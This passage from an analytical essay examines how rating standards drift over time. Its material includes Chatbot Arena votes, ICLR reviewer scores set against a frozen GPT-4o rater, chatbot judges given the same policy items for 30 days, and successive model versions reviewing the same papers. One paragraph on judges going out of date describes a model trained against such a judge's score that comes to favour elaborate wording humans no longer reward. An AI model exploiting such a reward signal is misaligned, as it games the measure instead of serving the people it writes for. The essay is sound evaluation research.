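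### Harder prompts, altered models, a new page

Chen and colleagues also re-estimated the trend on subsets of votes where one or another outside cause should be weaker. The last column here divides each monthly rise by the subset's average share:

| Votes included | Rise per month, points | Average share | Rise relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Easy English prompts with one turn | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
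| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Two open-weight models | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Two models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Weakest third of pairs | 1.63 | 20.4% | 8% |
| Strongest third of pairs | 1.75 | 14.5% | 12% |

For models with stable answer length, the rise relative to their usual rejection rate is about the same as in the main estimate. In points, it is a third smaller, which on its own might suggest that changes in the models explain part of the trend.

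The most serious rival explanation is that prompts became harder. The log labels each prompt's language and whether it involves code or maths, and a language model tagged every prompt for difficulty by the same criteria. Adjusting for these labels barely changes the result (1.63 points a month). But the log doesn't include the prompts' text, so two prompts tagged as complex coding tasks are treated as equally hard even if the one from 2024 is far harder. Prompts that recur often allow a better test, which gives 1.61 points a month, but they have so few votes that the interval includes zero.

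Other work on Arena suggests that prompts may affect how people vote. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that votes without a winner were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts than on prompts in general, while how close the two models' ratings were hardly mattered. LMArena reports that coding and other hard prompts had increased substantially by 2025.

The comparisons are an indirect check on whether Arena's visitors moved toward demanding tasks in 2024. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 53% of the time on film recommendations and 97% on programming games in Python. A move toward demanding tasks should therefore have raised the stronger model's share of wins, but the share didn't rise. This isn't conclusive, because voters would reject both answers on tasks that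 neither model can do, and the comparison wouldn't change.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that, for unrecorded features of prompts to cancel the trend, prompts as a whole would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes on a given pair. The recorded features explain 2%. The calculation assumes that the unrecorded features are as closely related to the trend as the recorded ones.

A company can also run a fixed model with new instructions or a new length limit. This would often change how much the model writes. The researchers checked 40 models for stable length, and only 8 passed. The rise also appears among those 8 and among open-weight models, which no company can quietly retrain.

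The last possible explanation for the trend is Arena's own page, whose code changed 56 times during the study. Measuring the trend only within the periods between changes gives 1.03 points a month, and using only the eleven largest changes gives 2.61. Changes to the page are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, but its true rate is uncertain.

Some of the movement was also too sudden to be a gradual change in standards. Around 7 August 2024, when daily traffic rose by nearly a third, the share on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points, about as much as the average trend would add in five months. New visitors or different prompts seem more likely causes than a change of taste. Without that last week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

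### Subtracting what all the models share

If voters become stricter about every model, researchers can measure the shift on some models and subtract it from the change on others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 14% in March to 20% in June on pairs that include one model, and rises by 5 points on pairs that don't. Then only 1 of the 6 points is specific to that model.

Chen and colleagues did this for the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, seventeen had a significant upward trend, and the average was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked only its own model would probably have concluded that it was getting worse. After the correction, the average fell to 0.19 points, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

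The correction works whatever the shared cause is, whether stricter voters, harder prompts or a new page. That is useful to someone who only wants to know whether a particular model has deteriorated, but it also means the correction's success is not evidence that voters were the cause.

Arena already anchors its analysis of scores over time to a frozen model, fixing Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 points and scoring every other model relative to it. This puts scores from different months on a common scale, but it can't correct the share of "both are bad" votes, because Bradley-Terry scores describe only differences between models. Because the anchor is a single model, every other model would also appear to improve if voters came to dislike something peculiar to Mixtral's answers.

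### Stricter about everything, or about one view?

The voters' severity, or general harshness, changed on Arena. Their votes are the largest body of evidence that a standard shared by many people can change over time. Such standards can also become more lenient. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

Scores drift toward prevailing opinion only if they follow opinion on the subject of the answer. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, but nobody surveyed them, or the public, about how good a chatbot's answer ought to be. The log also doesn't record what anyone asked, so no vote can be linked to a contested public question.

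The steady comparisons don't rule out drift toward prevailing opinion. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's early prompts into 600 topics, and the largest topic held about 1% of the prompts. If 1% of votes concerned one political issue, and the stronger model's share of those votes moved by 10 points, its overall share would move by 0.1 points, which is within the study's 2024 margin of error of 1.9 points. Shifts could also cancel out, because sometimes the stronger model would express the newly popular view and sometimes the weaker one would.

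Arena has released some votes with the text, so researchers could pick out prompts on issues with good polling. Bakshi and colleagues use two such releases, with 106,134 votes from the summer of 2024 and 135,634 from April to July 2025. If 1% of the votes concerned a given issue, each release would have little more than 1,000 votes on it, spread over hundreds of pairs of models. The sugar-tax example needed about 10,000 votes per win rate for a reasonably precise answer. The second release also covers newer models, so few pairs would appear in both.

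Saving the answers themselves would be more practical. Chen and colleagues suggest adding fixed prompts with fixed answers to the stream of votes, and asking separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. If some of the answers took opposite sides of a question that pollsters ask every year, the choice of the better answer would track support for a view, and the acceptability judgments would track how strict voters are.

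## Conference reviewers compared with a machine rater that did not change

Arena kept some of its chatbots fixed, but most archives of scores cover new material every year, such as new conference papers or answers from new models. Researchers can still look for drift in these archives if they keep a rater fixed instead of the material.

### Reviewers or papers?

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Suppose papers with long, elaborate words in their abstracts scored above average in 2018 but not in 2025. Reviewers may have stopped rewarding such words, or their standards may have stayed the same while the papers changed. Perhaps careful authors used to write more elaborately than others, but by 2025 everyone could do so with a chatbot's help, so elaborate words were no longer associated with good work. A year-by-year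 regression of scores on vocabulary would show the same decline in both cases.

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, tries to separate the two with a frozen rater, a language model that scored papers from every year in early 2025. For a feature $f$ of the papers, the human coefficient $\beta_{H,f}$ is the number of standard deviations by which the score rises, on average, when the feature rises by one standard deviation and the other measured features stay the same. The machine has its own coefficient, $\beta_{M,f}$. The human coefficient can move because the mix of papers changed ($C_f$) or because the reviewers' preferences did ($P_f$), while the machine's can move only because of the papers:

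$$\Delta\beta_{H,f} = C_f + P_f, \qquad \Delta\beta_{M,f} = C_f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_f = \Delta\beta_{H,f} - \Delta\beta_{M,f}$$

In an invented example, the human coefficient falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and the machine's falls from 0.09 to 0.06. Because the machine did not change, its decline of 0.03 is attributed to changes in the papers, and the other 0.05 of the human decline to changes in the reviewers. The machine doesn't have to be a good judge of papers, because a constant bias cancels out when one of its coefficients is subtracted from the other.

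The method requires that the machine stay the same, that both sides score the same papers, and that any change in the papers affect both coefficients equally. For the last condition, Zheng requires only that the two coefficients move in the same direction, which is too weak for the formula. If a new mix of papers lowered the human coefficient by 0.08 and the machine's by 0.02, the subtraction would attribute a decline of 0.06 to the reviewers, although none of them had changed. Zheng is more careful in one of the paper's figure captions, warning that a fixed rater alone "does not establish the comparability condition" that this reading requires.

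### Eight years of scores

The study covers 32,638 submissions from 2018 to 2025, with 124,615 human reviews and 81,850 machine reviews. Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) produced the machine reviews for *Gen-Review* between February and April 2025 using ChatPDF, a service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o family of models.

Zheng measures elaborate vocabulary by counting the syllables in words of three or more syllables, leaving out technical terms, and dividing by the length of the abstract. On this index, the average abstract rose from 32.7 in 2018 to 36.3 in 2023 and then jumped to 43.2 by 2025. The coefficients on vocabulary were:

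| Year | Papers with human scores | Human coefficient (standard error) | Machine coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 922 | +0.142 (0.039) | +0.080 (0.039) |
| 2019 | 1,419 | +0.081 (0.030) | +0.077 (0.030) |
| 2020 | 2,213 | +0.018 (0.024) | +0.101 (0.024) |
| 2021 | 2,594 | +0.060 (0.022) | +0.060 (0.023) |
| 2022 | 2,618 | +0.080 (0.022) | +0.113 (0.023) |
| 2023 | 3,797 | +0.015 (0.018) | +0.071 (0.019) |
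| 2024 | 7,262 | +0.024 (0.012) | +0.063 (0.014) |
| 2025 | 11,517 | −0.015 (0.009) | +0.082 (0.011) |

Between the first and last years, the human coefficient fell by 0.157 and the machine's rose by 0.002, so the formula gives a preference change of −0.159. That overstates the shift, because 2018 has both the highest human value and the fewest papers. When Zheng compares pooled data from 2018–2020 with pooled data from 2023–2025, the human coefficient falls by 0.049 and the machine's by 0.008. The preference change is about −0.04, a quarter of the first figure. The main test uses the trend over all eight years, in which the human coefficient fell by 0.010 a year relative to the machine's, with a 90% interval of 0.004 to 0.016.

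Vocabulary never made much difference to scores. In the early years, human reviewers scored a paper at the 90th percentile for elaborate words 0.075 standard deviations higher than a paper at the median, and by 2023–2025 the difference was 0.002. For the machine, the difference fell from 0.109 to 0.094. Together, all the text features in the regression explained less than 2% of the variation in human scores in every year.

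The link between technical jargon and human reviewers' scores fell in a similar way, from +0.085 to −0.013, so the decline isn't specific to decorative words. Reviewers still responded to other aspects of writing, giving slightly higher scores in both periods to abstracts with more varied sentence lengths. The machine's scores showed no clear link with sentence-length variation in either period.

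### Random word lists and shuffled years

The human coefficient might have fallen because of something that affects every feature, such as noisier scores in a fast-growing conference. To check, Zheng drew up forty random lists of moderately common words and tested each in place of the elaborate vocabulary. Their trends averaged −0.0005 a year with a standard deviation of 0.0033, and none reached the elaborate vocabulary's −0.0097. Shuffling the year labels thirty times didn't produce a trend of that size either. The reported p-values of 0.000 are too low, since forty lists can't support anything below about 0.02, but a general weakening of all the coefficients is still an unlikely explanation.

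The random lists can't rule out the careful-author explanation. Suppose human reviewers always rewarded careful work and never cared about long words, while the machine responded to the words themselves. Once chatbots let anyone write elaborate prose, long words would no longer be a sign of a careful author. The human coefficient would then drop and the machine's would stay the same, even though no reviewer had changed standards. The coefficient for a random list would stay near zero because those words were never linked to careful authors. An experiment could settle this by giving reviewers the same paper in plain and elaborate wording, and repeating the test every year.

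Zheng favours an economic interpretation, in which reviewers discounted a signal of quality once it became easy to produce, but adds that a change of taste would look the same. The timing gives this interpretation only modest support. The human coefficient fell relative to the machine's by 0.035 a year from 2022 to 2025, a clear trend. The estimated decline from 2018 to 2021 was 0.013 a year, which was too imprecise to be statistically significant but still steeper than the 0.010 a year for the whole period. The human coefficient had also been as low as +0.018 in 2020, well before ChatGPT.

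### What the machine read, and how it was asked

Reviewers and the machine read whole papers, but the study measures vocabulary only in the abstracts. Zheng looked for full texts and found that the available collections would distort the sample. For example, the acceptance rate among papers matched to a public preprint server was 25 percentage points higher than for the conference as a whole. If authors began using a chatbot to polish only their abstracts, the abstracts would become a poorer guide to the prose that reviewers read.

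The reviewers and the machine also read different versions of the papers. Authors revise their papers during the review period and again after acceptance. In a sample of 1,800 submissions, the share with a changed abstract rose from 12% in 2018 to 72% in 2021. Zheng recovered the abstracts as submitted for most years, and using them made the human decline slightly steeper, but the machine had scored the later PDFs. He argues that this affects the level of the machine's coefficient but not its flatness over time. That argument would be stronger if the share of revised papers had stayed constant.

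Zheng writes that all the machine reviews came from one prompt, whereas Demetrio and colleagues describe three. One was neutral, one required a positive review with a score of at least 6, and one required a negative review with a score of at most 5. So in about two thirds of the reviews, the prompt decided whether the review was positive or negative. This leaves little room for the scores to vary, although the machine is no less constant, because papers from every year received the same prompts. Even with the neutral prompt, nearly every paper scored above the acceptance line, most often 8 out of 10. The machine's coefficient probably reflects choices between neighbouring scores.

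The machine also scored fewer papers than human reviewers in 2025 (8,375 compared with 11,517), and the yearly coefficients use whatever scores were available for each. GPT-4o's training data may have included the older papers and their public reviews, but it can't have included the newest ones. So even with fixed weights, GPT-4o may have more information about papers from some years than others.

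AI may have written some of the reviews counted as human. A detector flagged 217 reviews from 2024 and 327 from 2025 as likely machine-written, under 1% in both years, and Demetrio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI may have helped write about 15% of the 2024 reviews. If those reviews favoured elaborate words as the frozen rater did, removing them would make the decline among human reviewers larger, so they are unlikely to have caused the result.

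### Scientists rating ideas from a language model

In November 2025, researchers at Duke University reported a study that kept an item fixed instead of a rater. The 63 participants were scientists from six departments, including 21 faculty members. In each of two waves, they rated seven research ideas for overall quality from 0 to 10, along with eight more specific criteria such as originality and clarity. GPT-4o had written six of the ideas. The seventh, the control, came from a published paper close to the participant's field and was identical in both waves. The time between waves varied among participants and did not predict how much their ratings of the control changed.

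After the first wave, the researchers fitted an AI judge to the ratings of 41 faculty members and used it to pick the AI-written ideas for the second. Fitting cut the judge's prediction error on held-out ideas from 15.35 to 1.86. The second batch of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first, while the unchanged control ideas gained 0.44 points. Without the control, a developer would normally report the 0.29 points as an improvement. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control from the same person's change on the AI ideas, much as Chen and colleagues re-anchored verdicts on frozen pairs in Arena. After this correction, the average change was −0.16 points, with a 95% interval of −0.77 to +0.45.

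The correction removed the evidence for an improvement but didn't rule one out, since the interval includes the original 0.29. One control idea per person is a noisy measure, because people often gave the same idea quite different marks the second time. The rise in the control scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points depending on how the researchers treated outliers, and was statistically significant under only some of those choices.

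People may also like an idea better when they see it again. If so, subtracting the control's rise would take too much off the ratings of the new AI ideas. The researchers had 24 other participants rate the same seven ideas twice. Ratings rose by 0.13 points, with an interval of −0.24 to +0.51. This result doesn't show a familiarity effect, but it also doesn't rule out one as large as the control's entire rise.

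The weight participants put on each criterion didn't change significantly, so the movement looks like a change in severity. Zheng couldn't have detected such a change at ICLR because he rescaled the scores within each year, which removed any general rise or fall. A developer who wants to track both how severely raters score and what they reward needs an unchanged item for the first and an unchanged rater for the second.

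### A fitted judge grows old unnoticed

An AI judge that a developer fits to past human scores learns what people rewarded at that time. If people later stop rewarding elaborate words, the judge will go on doing so, and the usual check may not reveal it. Developers typically check a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. When all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, and vocabulary is unrelated to everything else that affects the scores, its contribution to that correlation is the product of the two coefficients. With the ICLR figures,

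$$2018:\; 0.142 \times 0.080 \approx 0.011 \qquad\qquad 2025:\; -0.015 \times 0.082 \approx -0.001$$

The correlation would fall by about 0.013. A drop of this size would take the correlation across the whole ICLR dataset from 0.245 to roughly 0.23, a change too small to notice. Zheng compares the 0.245 with an agreement of around 0.34 between human reviewers in studies of journals, and concludes that the machine agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. The two figures are different statistics, but a developer who looked only at overall agreement would probably have been satisfied.

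The outdated preference matters more when a language model is trained to raise the machine's score. In 2023–2025, the machine scored papers at the 90th percentile for elaborate words 0.094 standard deviations above papers at the median, although human reviewers no longer rewarded such words. If the words themselves cause this difference, and a developer uses the score as a reward with a penalty strength of 0.1, a model that started out writing plain and elaborate versions equally often would end up writing the elaborate one 72% of the time.

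The ICLR study doesn't demonstrate this ageing directly. Nobody fitted its machine rater to the 2018 scores, and the rater can't simply be a copy of the early reviewers, because they gave credit for varied sentences and it did not. Zheng predicts that the older the human scores behind a judge, the more it will overvalue elaborate words compared with today's reviewers. One test would be to fit one judge to the reviews of 2018–2020 and another, in the same way, to those of 2023–2025. The Duke researchers did fit a judge to human ratings, but their raters' criteria hardly changed between waves, so the judge had little chance to become outdated.

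A developer needs new human scores to detect an outdated judge. Rerunning the judge on old items would show whether a provider had altered it, but not whether human raters' preferences had changed while the judge stayed the same. The developer has to estimate how much current raters reward each feature and compare that with how much the judge rewards it.

### Putting political answers to the same test

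The design could be applied to contested public questions by comparing answers by the side they take instead of by their vocabulary. A developer with rated chatbot answers from 2024 and 2026 would label each answer on the sugar tax as for or against. One open-weight model with a fixed prompt would then score all of them within a few weeks, in random order, so any fault in the setup would affect both years equally.

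Say that human raters in 2024 scored answers in favour of the tax 0.05 standard deviations above answers against it, and that by 2026 the advantage had grown to 0.15. The frozen rater's advantage for the same answers grew from 0.02 to 0.05, perhaps because newer answers in favour cited better evidence. The preference change is then

$$P = (0.15-0.05)-(0.05-0.02) = 0.07$$

If national support for the tax rose by 15 points over the same period, human scores moved by a little under 0.05 standard deviations for every ten-point rise in support. As with pass-through, the developer would need to test other issues, and those on which opinion did not change would serve the same purpose as the random word lists.

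A model trained on text up to 2024 may mark down a correct answer from 2026 because it mentions a law that isn't in the model's training data. If most answers that mention the law favour the tax, the frozen rater's advantage for pro-tax answers will shrink, and the formula will overstate the change in human preference. Supplying the missing facts in the prompt would help, as long as they don't include poll results, which could cause a bandwagon effect.

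No published study appears to have applied an unchanging machine rater to political or moral answers in this way. The nearest work concerns the V-Dem project, which asks experts to rate how democratic each country is. Political scientists have argued over whether those ratings fell because countries became less democratic or because the experts became more pessimistic. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two language models code the same indicators. The models largely agreed with the experts for many countries. Where they differed, one was consistently too pessimistic and the other consistently too favourable, and they were of little help with the countries on which the experts disagreed most.

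A comparison over time would cancel out a rater's consistent bias but not a poor response to change, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to expect a poor response. It tested newer models on 53 V-Dem indicators for 2023, and all of them did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. The models answered from memory, and the expert ratings were public before the models were trained, so they may have got some of the other ratings right by recalling them. A rater that reads the answer it is scoring depends less on memory, but it could still lag on issues that have changed.

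Language models have different political leanings, so a study of political answers would be better with several frozen raters than with one. If human raters increasingly favored one side relative to all of them, a blind spot in a single model would be a less likely explanation. One of the raters could be a model limited to the knowledge of an earlier period, like the one in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which uses twelve contested moral questions on subjects such as euthanasia and capital punishment. The researchers checked in advance that the model's answers gave an evaluation and not just a description, and any frozen rater of moral answers would need to pass the same check.

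## AI judges given the same task again, day after day and version after version

An AI judge can serve as a fixed rater only while its provider leaves it unchanged. Many people use whatever model a chatbot service currently runs, and they usually can't tell when the provider replaces it. Researchers have given such systems the same task on successive days and with successive versions to see how much the scores change.

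### The same 55 items for 30 days

For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score the same 55 items twice a day for 30 days in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Forty items were presidential actions, from Obama's 2009 stimulus act to the 2026 intervention in Venezuela. The chatbots scored each from −5 to +5 for its effect on the American population over 50 years. The other 15 were hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college, scored from 1 to 5.

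Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces of Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 (at two effort settings). He opened a new temporary chat each time so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the scores. The chatbots scored policies rather than other models' outputs, but the task resembles an AI judge's because they had to give a number to an unchanged text.

Let $v(x,t,i)$ be the score that a chatbot gives item $x$ on day $t$ in run $i$, where $i$ is 1 or 2. The drift over $d$ days is the average absolute difference between scores given $d$ days apart:

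$$\text{drift}(d) = \frac{1}{4(30-d)}\sum_{t}\sum_{i,j}\big|v(x,t+d,i)-v(x,t,j)\big|$$

Averaged over the 40 actions, the differences were:

| Scores compared | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day (Claude and Gemini) | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart (Claude and Gemini) | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

The two Opus settings differed by only 0.38, so they are an exception to the last row. Mistral was less consistent than the others, for reasons that became clear later.

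Much of the rise between the first two rows came within a single day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the order of the items, which he changed every day but kept the same for both runs on a given day. A day's news could hardly change the verdict on a law from 2010. The drift then grew slowly, with scores 25 days apart differing by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart. For the reforms, the drift grew less or not at all.

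The measure ignores direction and can miss a modest shift among scores that already vary, so these small figures don't mean that average scores moved by only 0.06 to 0.14 points. Suppose a chatbot gives an action +2 half the time and +3 half the time, so that any two of its scores differ by 0.5 on average. If 25 days later it gives +3 three times out of four, its average has risen by 0.25, but a score from the first day and a score from the last still differ by 0.5 on average.

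The study also doesn't compare the changes with polls, so it measures their size but can't show whether they followed public opinion. The chatbots could have found polls through web search, but they were prompted to rely on empirical evidence, not political judgement. Public opinion about a 2017 tax law is also unlikely to change much in a month. Vasilyev published all 16,500 scores, so other researchers could calculate the direction of change for each action and compare it with polls taken in the same weeks.

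### Three changes behind unchanged names

The larger shifts in the data came from changes in the services. Each day Vasilyev asked the Claude models when their knowledge ended. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered the end of August. On those days its comments were 16% longer and its average score for the reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67, while its scores for the presidential actions barely changed. On 22 September it answered January again and its comments returned to their normal length. Anthropic's service was probably running a different model or configuration under the same name on the other six days.

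Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September, and the main visible change was a renamed option. The average size of Mistral's action scores, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. This one step accounts for most of Mistral's drift, which reached about 1.0 by day 25.

The same step brought Mistral's action scores closer to the average of the other four configurations, reducing the gap from 0.85 points to 0.51. If Vasilyev had scored the items only at the start and end of the month, the change could have looked like a gradual move toward a consensus.

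Opus 5 became more neutral on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. At the higher effort setting, 14% of its action scores were zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September, and scores at both settings moved together. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, though Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. He doesn't know the cause. He chose the five days after looking at the data, which makes a chance pattern more likely. However, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly when all the days before the release were compared with all the days after it.

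During those five days, Opus's scores moved toward zero for all four administrations. Actions of the second Trump administration, which averaged −2.95 across the chatbots over the month, therefore scored higher than usual, and Obama's, which averaged +2.65, scored lower. Including items from both sides makes it possible to distinguish this general move toward neutrality from a shift in Trump's favor, which his scores alone might have suggested.

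### Longer records of what chatbots answer

Two projects have followed models for several months, but they measure how models answer political questions, not how they grade answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The study used 573 questions and 22 variations of the prompt, for a total of 12,606 combinations.

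The researchers separated questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the state of the race from questions whose answers might. If answers to the first kind change, the model or its settings have probably changed. The first kind serves much the same purpose as the issues in the pass-through calculation on which opinion didn't change.

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts in the answers they studied. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, and others have no known explanation. The changes were often mild but appeared across many questions. They detected the changes by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A change in the embedding shows that the answer is different, but not which political side it moved toward.

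In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally politically neutral but drifted slightly to the right. The drift was larger for some topics and models, and it often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more over time.

If a model's committed answers lean left, hedging more can make it appear to move right, because replacing some of those answers with neutral ones shifts its average position rightward even if it never gives a right-wing answer. Researchers could distinguish hedging from a real move to the right by counting left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning answers instead of averaging them. Even a real move to the right would be drift toward prevailing opinion only if a specified population had moved right on the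 same topics.

In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, a case study of GPT models, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) found that political biases changed across updates but persisted.

A model's answers may be a poor guide to its grading. A chatbot that has started to speak more favourably about tariffs might still pick the better-argued of two essays when that essay opposes them. To find out, researchers would have to have the same versions answer questions and grade essays. They would also have to plan ahead, because they usually can't recover what a chatbot would have answered a month ago, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. The think tank calls for systems that question models regularly, such as daily or weekly, on a wide range of topics.

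### Which survey wave do models match best?

If models absorb current attitudes, their answers should match recent surveys better than old ones. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested this in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, using the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and ethics. They used 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three waves (roughly 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). They measured alignment with the same score that *Reward Model Perspectives* used for reward models. A score of 1 means two distributions of opinion are identical.

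The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the latest wave best. However, the comparison covers only countries that a given model already matched fairly well in that wave. The researchers kept a country if the model's alignment with it was within 0.02 of the alignment of the average answer from people worldwide. Some countries probably passed partly by luck that wouldn't extend to the earlier waves, so the selection may have biased the comparison toward the latest wave. Choosing the countries with half of the questions and comparing the waves with the other half would reduce this problem.

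Each model was prompted to give a distribution of answers "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". A model could do this well using knowledge of how people tend to answer surveys, regardless of which answers it would favour when grading.

Liu and colleagues suggest that contemporary raters may have pulled the models toward recent opinion, because most of the human feedback used in fine-tuning is recent, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that the growth of mobile internet and social media has increased the amount of recent text available for training, which could produce the same result without any raters. Asking the same model the survey questions before and after it trains on human feedback would help separate the two explanations. If the model already matched the latest survey wave best before that training, raters couldn't be the whole cause. Bhatia and colleagues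 found that ordinary preference data usually moved a model's stances very little, which also gives some reason to doubt that raters are the main cause.

A model that matches the latest wave of interviews may still be out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about three years after the last interviews, so the comparison can't show whether the model reflects changes during that time.

### Successive versions review the same papers

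A study of paper reviews provides direct evidence about how grading changes between versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review submissions to the 2027 edition of ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose reviewers Zheng studied. Each model rated a paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). For the main sample of 24 papers, the share of reviews with a 3 or 4 was:

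| Reviewer | Share rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |

Larger random samples gave similar results. On 183 submissions, the share on the accept side fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject and none went the other way. On 60 submissions, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Running the same version twice moved at most 5 of the 24 papers in the main sample between accept and reject, so chance can't explain the difference between versions.

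Not every new version was harsher. OpenAI's models were already strict, with shares between 0% and 29%, and three of their four generational updates changed the share by 12 points or less. By contrast, Guo reports that Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking found a shift in severity in all five of its comparisons between versions.

Stating the acceptance rate in the prompt didn't make the versions agree. When Guo told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 put 92% of the papers on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 12%. A developer can't assume that such an instruction will keep a scale constant after an update.

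ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo registered tests against them in advance. So far, the AI verdicts can be compared only with the human reviewers' initial ratings. On the main sample, Opus 4.6 was 51 points above the human share and Opus 5.5 was 19 points below it, so the later version was closer to the human share but had moved past it.

A similar overall share also wouldn't show that a model and the reviewers favour the same papers. Guo asked Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 for each paper's percentile among all submissions, without asking for a review. The percentiles from Opus 4.6 correlated at 0.17 with human ratings, compared with 0.31 for Opus 5.5. With only about two dozen papers, this is weak evidence of an improvement.

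### Critique, scorer and verdict

An AI reviewer might become harsher because it finds more faults in a paper, or because it gives a lower rating for the same faults. To tell which, Guo removed every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection from the reviews that two versions of the reviewer had written of the same papers. Each version then rated both sets of critiques in new sessions.

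Call the earlier version 1 and the later one 2. Let $R_v$ be the share of papers that version $v$ accepts in its own reviews, and $S_{ab}$ the share it would accept when version $b$ rates the critiques that version $a$ wrote. The change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ is the sum of three terms:

$$\text{critique} = \tfrac12\big[(S_{21}-S_{11})+(S_{22}-S_{12})\big]$$

$$\text{scorer} = \tfrac12\big[(S_{12}-S_{11})+(S_{22}-S_{21})\big]$$

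$$\text{verdict} = (R_2-S_{22})-(R_1-S_{11})$$

The critique term is the effect of replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's. The scorer term is the effect of having the later version rate the same critiques. The verdict term is the change between versions in how much more generous a version's full review was than its rating of its own critique. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of 79 papers in its full reviews and 28% when it saw just its critiques, a gap of 37 points. For Opus 5.5 the shares were 14% and 7%, a gap of 7 points, so the verdict term is 7 − 37 = −30 points.

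| Versions compared | What the scorer saw | Papers | Total change, points | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | Critique only | 79 | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Hydrogen | Critique only | 24 | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol and 6.1 Sol | Critique only | 24 | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | Critique and paper | 22 | −68 | −36 | −14 | −18 |
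| GPT-6 Sol and 6.1 Sol | Critique and paper | 24 | −25 | −21 | −12 | +9 |

For Opus and Gemini, a large part of the change comes from what the later version writes about a paper. Another model rewrote the Opus critiques in neutral language. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and still lowered the accept share by 24 points. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses and judged that the papers supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to find many more genuine faults, though this check relies on another AI judge.

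The other two terms are less stable. Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 toward the same text when it saw only the critique, but harsher when it also saw the paper. The GPT result changed even more, probably in part because both versions accepted so few critiques without the paper (2% to 8%) that the critique term could not fall much.

Most of this looks like a change in severity, the kind that Chen and colleagues found among Arena's voters. But the versions also differed in what they commented on. Opus 4.6 mentioned novelty in 18% of its reviews, while later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%. The order of the papers changed somewhat too. The percentiles that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 gave to 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 between two runs of the same version on the main sample. On political answers, a similar change in criteria could favour one side without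 any change in the judge's political leaning. If a new version looked harder for claims that go beyond the evidence, the side whose answers contained more of them would score lower relative to the other.

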